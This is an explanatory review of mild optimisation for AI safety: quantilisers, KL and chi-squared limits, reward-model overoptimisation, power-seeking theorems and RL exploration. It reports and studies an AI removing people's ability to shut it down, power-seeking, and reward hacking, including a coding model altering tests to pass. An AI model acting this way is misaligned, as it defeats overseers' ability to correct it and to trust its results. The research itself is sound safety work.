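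This kind of trust is hard to justify when the harm is rare and severe. To be 95% sure that people take a disastrous action less than once in a million decisions, designers would need to observe about three million decisions without a disaster. There may be enough records for share trading or driving, but there are none for a job that nobody has done before. Old records also become less relevant when the tools change, since people who trade by hand may behave differently with software that can place a thousand orders a second.

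Even with a good base distribution, the designers still have to choose q. Demski and Garrabrant compare the acceptable level of risk to a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning, and a business would have an incentive to keep turning it.

For example, suppose a company starts at q = 0.1 and halves q every three months as long as nothing has gone wrong. The agent makes 1,000 decisions in each period. The highest-scoring action is disastrous and has a base probability of one in a million. In the first period, the chance of a disaster is about 1%. After a year, q has fallen to 0.0125, and there is an 86% chance that the company has seen only better results. If it keeps halving q for another nine months, the chance of a disaster in that time is about two in three. The company would be relying on its clean first year, which is weak evidence that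 the next cut is safe.

Writing the minimum q into a contract or a law would help with this temptation, but not with a proxy for which every setting of q is bad. Armstrong discussed this case in 2017 by imagining a plot of each action's proxy score against its hidden harm. If the only high-scoring actions are the harmful ones, any selection for score will select for harm. He regarded this mainly as a sign of a terrible proxy.

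Armstrong also considered an agent that chooses among all actions whose score is within some percentage of the best. Such an agent would exclude mediocre actions more reliably than a quantiliser does, but it is more likely to be left with only harmful ones, because a single action with an extremely high score can raise the threshold for all the others.

His more promising suggestion is to arrange the task so that safe ways of succeeding exist. If the AI's job is to make one paperclip, designers can cap its score at one and give it some steel, a machine for melting and stretching the steel, and a pair of robot arms. People can see how to make a paperclip from these, so at least one safe plan scores highly, and it probably has many small variations. These ordinary plans would then make up most of the top of the ranking. Designers can't easily use this approach for a problem whose solution they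 can't picture.

### Do mild agents still seek power?

An agent can come into conflict with people even if it doesn't pursue its goal to the limit. One commenter gave the example of an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips. People would shut the AI down if they knew of this goal, so its surest way to achieve it may be to remove their ability to interfere. The commenter considered quantilisation a dead end for roughly this reason.

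Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli give a mathematical version of this objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They prove that many decision rules, including satisficing and one form of quantilising, tend to seek power for most goals. Seeking power here means moving to positions from which an agent could do well under a wide range of goals, for example by staying alive and keeping its options open.

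Turner and Tadepalli's simplest illustration uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser goes right in four of the six because two of the three outcomes require survival, so it need not value survival for its own sake. If an assignment makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's makes that fruit the best outcome instead. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable when changing its goal in this way redirects its choice.

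The theorem for quantilisers compares a small set of options, A, with a larger set, B. It requires the following:

- The agent has finitely many options, each of which leads to some outcome or to a lottery over outcomes.
- B contains n copies of A. This means that swapping some outcomes for others turns A into part of B, that this can be done in n separate ways, and that the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged.
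- The base distribution gives every option the same probability.

Reassigning a utility function's values among the outcomes produces different versions of it. According to the theorem, for any utility function and every q, the versions that make the quantiliser more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

The result for satisficers has the same form and applies to a satisficer that picks at random among all options that meet its threshold. It can be weaker than it sounds, because the theorem doesn't count ties. In the Pac-Man example with a threshold of 3, survival is more likely than death in two of the six versions and equally likely in the other four.

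Turner concluded that maximising too hard is not the main difficulty. In his view, any rule that chooses by expected utility is easy to direct at a bad goal, and making the rule milder doesn't change that. This is a serious objection to satisficing. How strongly it applies to quantilising depends on the third condition, because a uniform base distribution contains no information about which options are typical or safe, and Taylor proposed using a distribution that contains this information.

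The difference can determine the result. Suppose an agent has one ordinary option and two power-seeking ones, each with a different outcome. There are six ways to rank them.

| Base probabilities (ordinary, power-seeking, power-seeking) | q | Rankings that favour seeking power | Rankings that favour the ordinary option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
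| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.03 | 2 | 4 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 4 | 2 |

With the second base distribution and q = 0.1, the agent has at most a 20% chance of choosing one of the two power-seeking options, even when both rank above the ordinary one. The tendency to seek power returns once q is as small as the base probability of a single power-seeking option. Even a 20% chance would be intolerable if seeking power meant seizing control of a government, so a safe agent would need a base distribution in which such a seizure is far rarer than one in a hundred.

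Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to non-uniform base distributions in which every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A. The distribution of actions by people who rarely seek power doesn't meet this condition, so the conjecture would not cover a quantiliser that imitates them. It might cover one that imitates people whose jobs routinely involve accumulating money, staff or computing power.

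It is less certain that these theorems apply to trained systems. The theorems count reassigned utility functions, but designers don't pick goals by shuffling values at random, so a two-to-one count doesn't mean that a real AI has a two-in-three chance of seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli state that they have not proved that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. They also list situations where the results don't apply or give little cause for concern, such as an AI that shares human interests or a decision rule that can't be retargeted.

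Turner and Tadepalli discuss training using the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning method, explored so poorly that it never left the first room, whatever the reward for items elsewhere, so it was not retargetable towards the other rooms. A method that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room when the sword becomes more valuable than the key in the first one. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. They call it speculation that advanced training would therefore produce systems that seek power in the real world. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems, including theirs, bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence.

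## Does staying close to typical behaviour prevent exploitation of the goal?

Researchers have tested KL penalties, best-of-n sampling and a few small quantilisers to see whether staying close to a base distribution stops a system from raising its proxy score at the expense of the true goal. The answer depends heavily on how designers measure closeness.

### What each method limits

A system's policy, π, is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its possible outputs. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

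Σ π(a) U(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / γ(a))

The first sum is the average proxy score, and the second is the KL distance from the base distribution γ. The best policy is

π*(a) = γ(a) × e^(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the score, which gives U(a) = β log(π*(a)/γ(a)) + β log Z, and put the result into the first expression. That expression becomes

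β log Z − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π*(a))

Only the last sum depends on π. It is the KL distance from π to π*, which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

This formula doesn't limit how much likelier an output can become, but best-of-n sampling does. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores below some output. Ignoring ties, a draw of that output is chosen only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so the method multiplies the output's probability by n × u^(n−1). This factor never exceeds n, which it approaches for the highest-scoring outputs. Averaging its logarithm over the chosen outputs gives the KL distance of best-of-n from the base distribution, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this is 3.6 nats (the unit of KL distance when using natural logarithms). A quantiliser makes every output it keeps 1/q times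 as likely, so its distance is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01.

### One rare disaster at the same distance

Suppose a disastrous action has a base probability of one in a trillion. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in ten billion decisions. Now consider a policy that takes the action with probability α and otherwise follows the base distribution. Its KL distance is very nearly

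α log(α / 10⁻¹²) + (1 − α) log(1 − α)

At α = 0.184, the first term is 4.77 and the second is −0.17, for a total of 4.6 nats. This policy is as close to the base distribution as the quantiliser is, but it causes the disaster 18% of the time, nearly two billion times as often as the quantiliser does.

This can happen because KL distance averages the logarithms of probability ratios. The policy makes the disaster 184 billion times as likely, but the logarithm of 184 billion is only about 26. Even if the disaster's base probability were a trillion times smaller, a policy at the same KL distance could still cause it about 9% of the time. The quantiliser's limit would fall by a factor of a trillion.

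Chi-squared (χ²) distance is a stricter measure than KL. It averages the factors themselves instead of their logarithms, then subtracts 1. The 0.01-quantiliser multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by 100, so its χ² distance is 99. The table shows how likely the one-in-a-trillion action can become under each kind of limit, with each limit set so that the 0.01-quantiliser just meets it.

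| What the designers limit | Limit | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The factor for every single action | 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| χ² distance | 99 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL distance | 4.6 nats | 18% |

These are worst cases. A system trained with a KL penalty would reach the 18% only if the disaster scored about 26β higher than everything else on the proxy goal. The protection a KL penalty gives therefore depends on how much the proxy can overrate something rare.

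### Small worlds and simple games

The early experiments deliberately gave agents a faulty reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* used a grid of 25 squares, one of which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The grid also had one, two or four good squares worth 0.9 each, and empty squares were worth 0.1. An ordinary learning agent kept returning to the faulty square. A quantilising agent explored the grid and then settled on a random square among those whose displayed reward passed a threshold. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

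| Good squares | Ordinary agent | Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | Quantilising, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four good squares and one faulty one, a random choice would be right four times in five and average 0.72, and the agents came close to that. With one good square and one faulty one, a random choice would average 0.45, but the agents did worse. Individual runs also varied widely, as expected if each agent ended up on either a good square or the faulty one.

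Quantilising helped here because there were at least as many good ways to score as faulty ones. The paper proves that if high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are faulty, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of a possible 1 per step. It also warns against choosing at random among high-scoring policies, because many of them might be different routes to the same faulty square, and then choosing at random would give no protection.

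Carey then tested quantilisers on video games, using human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed between two hills to reach a finish line, and the proxy goal was the car's position to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forwards, and the proxy was how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The quantilisers learned to imitate the best-scoring demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01.

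Agents trained only on the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers. The quantilisers always scored higher than these agents on the true goal, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

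Pinball should have been the best case for quantilisers, since it is the only one of the three games in which Taylor's guarantee applies. A shortage of data was probably one difficulty. Carey had 380 pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games, which is very little for a neural network to learn from. The 1/q bound describes an ideal quantiliser, and a learned copy may do worse.

### Language models and learned rewards

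Companies commonly train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true goal. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

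The true score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the true gain well:

best-of-n: d × (c₁ − c₂ d)

reinforcement learning: d × (c₁ − c₂ log d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the method and the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

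On the best-of-n curve, the gain disappears at four times the KL distance of the peak. If the peak came at n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, the gain would fall to zero at 23.6 nats, which takes about 50 billion draws. Increasing n past the peak therefore erodes the gain slowly, at least when the errors resemble those in this experiment.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at any given KL distance than training without one, but the true score was no better. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a limit of 10 nats does not allow the same amount of exploitation for both.

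Regressional Goodhart can't easily explain the fall, because independent, bell-curve noise in the proxy would only make the gains smaller. The fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with GPT-4's judgements used as a stand-in for the true goal.

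Jacek Karwowski and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in 2024. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best policies for the proxy and the true goal diverge once optimisation reaches a boundary of what is possible along which the two rewards favour different directions. Suppose a robot can clean for up to ten hours and now spends 2 on floors and 2 on windows. The proxy counts each floor hour as 1 and each window hour as 0.2, and the true goal does the reverse. The robot at first adds time to both, mostly to floors, until it spends 7 hours on floors and 3 on windows, which raises the true value from 2.4 to 4.4. All ten hours are now in use, so it can raise the proxy further only by taking time from windows, and it ends with 10 hours on floors and a true value of 2. A limit on how far the robot can move from its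 original behaviour works if it stops the robot near the point where the hours run out.

Where to stop depends on how much the designers know about the true goal. Aouad and colleagues measure this by M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question. No policy within a KL distance K of the base can then gain more than

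σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of that many is only moderately better than average. Raising K beyond roughly log(pM) adds little true value and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true goal and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M itself explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than they support either curve. Results were similar when the team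 reweighted the answers to mimic the effect of a KL penalty, but the team did not train a language model against the proxies.

### When the proxy makes enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. The table compares a heavy tail, where this chance is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t). In each row, a policy produces an error of size t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves normally, which raises the average proxy score by about 10 points.

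| Error size t | How often the policy produces it | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail | χ² distance, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with a smaller and smaller KL distance by choosing larger errors and choosing them less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can make the average proxy score arbitrarily high while the KL distance shrinks towards zero. The true value may be no better than before training, because the policy nearly always behaves as it did then. With a light tail, the KL distance needed for the 10 points stays near 10 nats. In this example, a limit on χ² distance stops the policy from exploiting the heavy tail, because the χ² distance needed rises as the errors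 get larger.

Their paper also covers a policy that samples from all outputs above a score threshold, as a quantiliser does with its base distribution. Suppose the errors in the score are independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base distribution. If they have a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising with the threshold. A quantiliser's bound on harm therefore still holds when the tail is heavy, but the quantiliser may no longer improve on its base distribution.

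The reward models the team tested looked less worrying. The team used two public models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. If a system produced the best one 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and its average score by only about 0.02, so a KL penalty would strongly discourage it.

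This is good evidence about those two models, but not about other kinds of reward, such as trading profits, which are known to have heavy tails. Capping the reward would rule out the arbitrarily high scores in the proof, but it would also remove a trading agent's incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### Staying close to a model of people

A language model used as the base distribution only predicts what people would do, and its predictions can be wrong. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. A system that matches the model exactly will take that action 1% of the time, so its KL divergence from human behaviour is infinite even though its divergence from the model is zero.

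Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap matters most in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program as a possible account of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that fits people's behaviour so far. A slightly longer program describes people who behave the same way until some event first happens, and who then pursue the proxy goal as hard as they can.
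2. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the predictor considers the longer program about a million times less likely.
3. The event has never happened, so both programs fit all the data equally well. More data of the same kind cannot change the odds.
4. When the event does happen, the predictor therefore gives the switch a probability of roughly one in a million. A system that always switches pays about 14 nats once, and can then go on pursuing the proxy at almost no further cost.

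More training data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. Their argument is weaker against a quantiliser that chooses whole plans, because at q = 0.1 it would make the switch at most about once in 100,000 opportunities, though that is still more often than people who would never make it.

No real language model is an ideal predictor, so the team ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The team then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, keeping its KL distance from the original model over each whole conversation within a firm limit of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

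The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, so a long exchange of silences scored reliably. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from typical behaviour, the teacher used much of it early to establish the silence, after which staying silent required very little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. At 10 nats, it established the silence only part of the time.

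If a policy stays within 10 nats of the base policy and always behaves in a certain way, the base policy must behave that way with a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a troubled student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the one limited to 10 nats 85% of the time, and over the one limited to 20 nats 89% of the time. Under the same total limit, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies, although their average distance from the base policy per word was smaller.

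The outcome was bad rather than dangerous, and the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The proof relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises the score, but silence was simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that a system can find an unhelpful habit within a fairly tight KL limit.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious model of people as a remedy. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible account of the demonstrators assigns. The probability left over is the chance that it requests help from a human. If the true account is among the plausible ones, a system close to this model is at least as close to the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues also cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently, so they could not test it.

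### Penalising where actions lead

A system can also stay close to ordinary actions while drifting into unusual situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time to save money can push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore penalise a new policy according to how far the situations and actions it produces over time differ from the base policy's. They prefer χ² distance to KL distance, as did Audrey Huang and colleagues in mainly theoretical work on training from human preferences.

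Their theorem needs only a correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Suppose the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of r = 0.8, and proxy scores follow a bell curve. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 has a χ² distance of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80, so its true gain is at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8 = 0.25. At q = 0.1, the χ² distance is 9 and the proxy gain is 1.75, but the guaranteed gain falls to −0.06. At this correlation, designers who want a guaranteed improvement can therefore select only gently, although the actual gain could be much higher than the guaranteed minimum.

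The team tried several penalties in five tasks. In one, a traffic simulation, rewarding average speed led automated cars to block a motorway entrance. In another, the proxy for pandemic policy left out political downsides. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
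|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions only | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage. In the glucose task, whether a penalty counted situations mattered far more than whether it used KL or χ². For chatbot answers, χ² beat KL by less than the KL method varied between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the setting that scored best on the true reward, which designers usually cannot observe, so the table shows what a well-chosen penalty can do. Results at other settings also favoured χ² and situation-based penalties, which is reassuring for designers who have to guess the setting.

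### What carries over to current models

The language models in these experiments were smaller or older than the leading systems of 2026, so the measured peaks and percentages may not apply to those systems. The mathematics of the different limits still applies, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

The choice of measure matters more in long tasks. An agent that diverges from its reference model by only 0.01 nats per step accumulates 10 nats over 1,000 steps, as much as one of the silent teachers did over a whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total. Laidlaw and colleagues expected penalties on actions and penalties on situations to differ more once language models used tools and held longer conversations, which the models now do.

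More capable systems may also need tighter limits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe. The paper concludes that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. This supports restraint in general, but it concerns limits on capability rather than on distance from typical behaviour.

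None of these methods helps much if the reference model already exploits the goal. Suppose a coding model passes 5% of hard tasks by altering the tests, and those attempts receive the highest scores. A 0.1-quantiliser would then alter the tests half the time and best-of-10 about 40% of the time, and a policy only 3 nats from the reference model could alter them every time. The developers would have to remove this behaviour from the reference model before staying close to that model could offer much protection.

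## How far beyond typical behaviour can a restrained system reach?

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which it won, startled the people watching. David Silver, who led the project, later found that the program's model of human play had assigned that move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A limit on untypical behaviour would have made this excellent move rare.

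### Rare moves, alone and in sequence

Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, then had it play against different versions of itself. One network suggested moves and another predicted the winner. The search that combined them examined a move sooner if a human was likely to play it, but this advantage shrank as the search examined the move more. Human play therefore guided AlphaGo's choices without limiting it to moves a human would probably play. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, points out that Move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to make up for being so unlikely from a human.

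A quantiliser can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. AlphaGo's model of human play gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a quantiliser using that model as its base would choose the move at most 1% of the time at q = 0.01 and 10% at q = 0.001. It could play the move every time only if q were 0.0001 or lower and it ranked the move highest. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a model's estimate for one position. If the real chance was 1 in 1,000, q = 0.001 would have been enough.

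A quantiliser that misses one brilliant move may not lose the game, because it would play another highly ranked move instead. It has more trouble with a plan that needs several rare moves, each with, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance even after the earlier ones have been played.

| Rare moves needed | Chance under human play | Quantilising each move, q = 0.001 | Quantilising the whole sequence, q = 0.001 |
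|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 5 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

An agent that plays all three moves half the time makes that sequence 500 billion times as likely as it is under human play, whichever way it quantilises.

The table is too pessimistic if one surprising move makes the next ones obvious. A strong player who saw move 37 on the board might find the follow-up without help, so the plan would need only one rare step. An agent may also get many chances. If a game offers 100 separate chances to play a brilliant 1-in-10,000 move, a 0.01-quantiliser that always ranks the brilliant move highest has a 63% chance of playing at least one. Restraint does the most damage to plans that need every one of several surprising steps.

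### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started from random play and improved by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first day of training.

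AlphaGo Zero could not have gone from random play to strong play under any useful limit on distance from its starting behaviour. Suppose 5 of the 200 legal moves are good at each turn. A random player would then make 50 good moves in a row about once in 10⁸⁰ attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned to play well through many rounds of training, with no constraint keeping it close to random play.

Dropping the restraint did no harm in Go. The rules determine exactly who has won and a game has no side effects, so the proxy goal was the same as the true goal. Every game of self-play also had a winner, so the program could learn from its first game onwards.

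Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why they expect language models to differ from Go-playing systems. A language model has vastly more possible outputs, so training that started from random text would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. Developers therefore start from a model that has already learned from human writing. This makes correct answers common enough to learn from, but it also means that most of what the model tries during training resembles what it could already do.

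### Success over many attempts

Researchers can measure reach more directly in language models, by drawing hundreds of answers to the same problem and counting the correct ones. The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems and training makes the correct ones more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

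Researchers compare the two models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is also the success rate of best-of-k sampling with a checker that never makes mistakes. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, a quantiliser with q = 1/k and the same checker would succeed with probability kp, or always if kp is above 1. The base model's pass@k is therefore a rough estimate of what a restrained system could achieve under a given limit if its proxy goal had no errors.

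Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 new mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
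| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model's results are encouraging for restrained systems. It failed nine times in ten on a single attempt, but a 256-fold limit would have put correct answers to more than two thirds of the problems within reach. After 450 steps of training, the trained model still solved less than half that share on a single attempt.

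The controversy is about the decline in the last column. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern across their tests. The trained model did better when the models had few attempts at each problem, but the base model overtook it when they had many. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding answers it could already produce but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

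Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it had solved in under 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model is weaker. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns fairly high probability to each successive word. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own more typical answers. But perplexity averages over the whole text, so it could miss a single very unlikely step, the mathematical equivalent of move 37. In an answer of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one token with a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, compared with a token that was certain.

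Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty, which keeps the trained model closer to the base model. The resulting model did about as well on one attempt as the model trained without the penalty, but much worse over 128 attempts, so staying closer to the base model did not automatically preserve its rarer solutions either.

### Longer and broader training

NVIDIA researchers argued in 2025 that such results came from stopping training too soon. Their method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, and they reported that this expands the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL also periodically resets the reference model. After a reset, the KL penalty measures distance only from the new reference, so it does not limit how far the final model ends up from the original.

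ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, attributed this to too little exploration and continued training with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a batch contains a correct answer rises from 1.6% with 16 attempts to 40% with 512. Larger batches can therefore let the model learn from rare successes.

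Their average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, compared with 62.0 when continuing with 16 attempts. The coding score rose from 52.0 to 54.2, compared with 52.7. These gains are modest and don't measure how many problems became newly solvable. Yue and colleagues had also increased the attempts per problem, from 8 to 32, and found that this helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

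A more direct test uses only problems that the base model has failed to solve. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collected school-level competition problems that small open models had failed 1,024 times in a row, then gave further-trained versions of those models 1,024 attempts each.

| Further training | Problems the base model had failed | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
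| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| ProRL, earlier model | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| ProRL, later model | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1 (reinforcement learning) | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B (distillation) | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B (distillation) | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Distillation trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. The comparison is rough because the models compared were trained from different base models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork-OR1 did better than the other reinforcement-learning models because its training encouraged more varied attempts.

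The smallest gains may be partly luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and a 64% chance of then solving it in another 1,024 attempts without further training. Rerunning the base models would show how many of the 115 problems they could solve in a second run.

Most of these problems were not exceptionally hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty using human-rated examples as a guide, and the median was 4 out of 10. So a solution can be ordinary for a human mathematician and still be almost out of reach for a model that learned from human writing. A quantiliser built on such a model would have the model's blind spots as well as people's.

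### Solutions gained and solutions lost

By 2026, several researchers had argued that the fall in pass@k hides two opposite effects. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that most training goes to problems where it cannot improve pass@256. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate its chance of failing all 256 attempts is about one in 10¹⁵. More training on that problem cannot usefully increase the chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but it still makes the model's answers less varied.

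In the main experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised success on one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered success within 256 attempts (pass@256) from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it failed more that the base model had solved. When the team trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such training can only make wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet tried.

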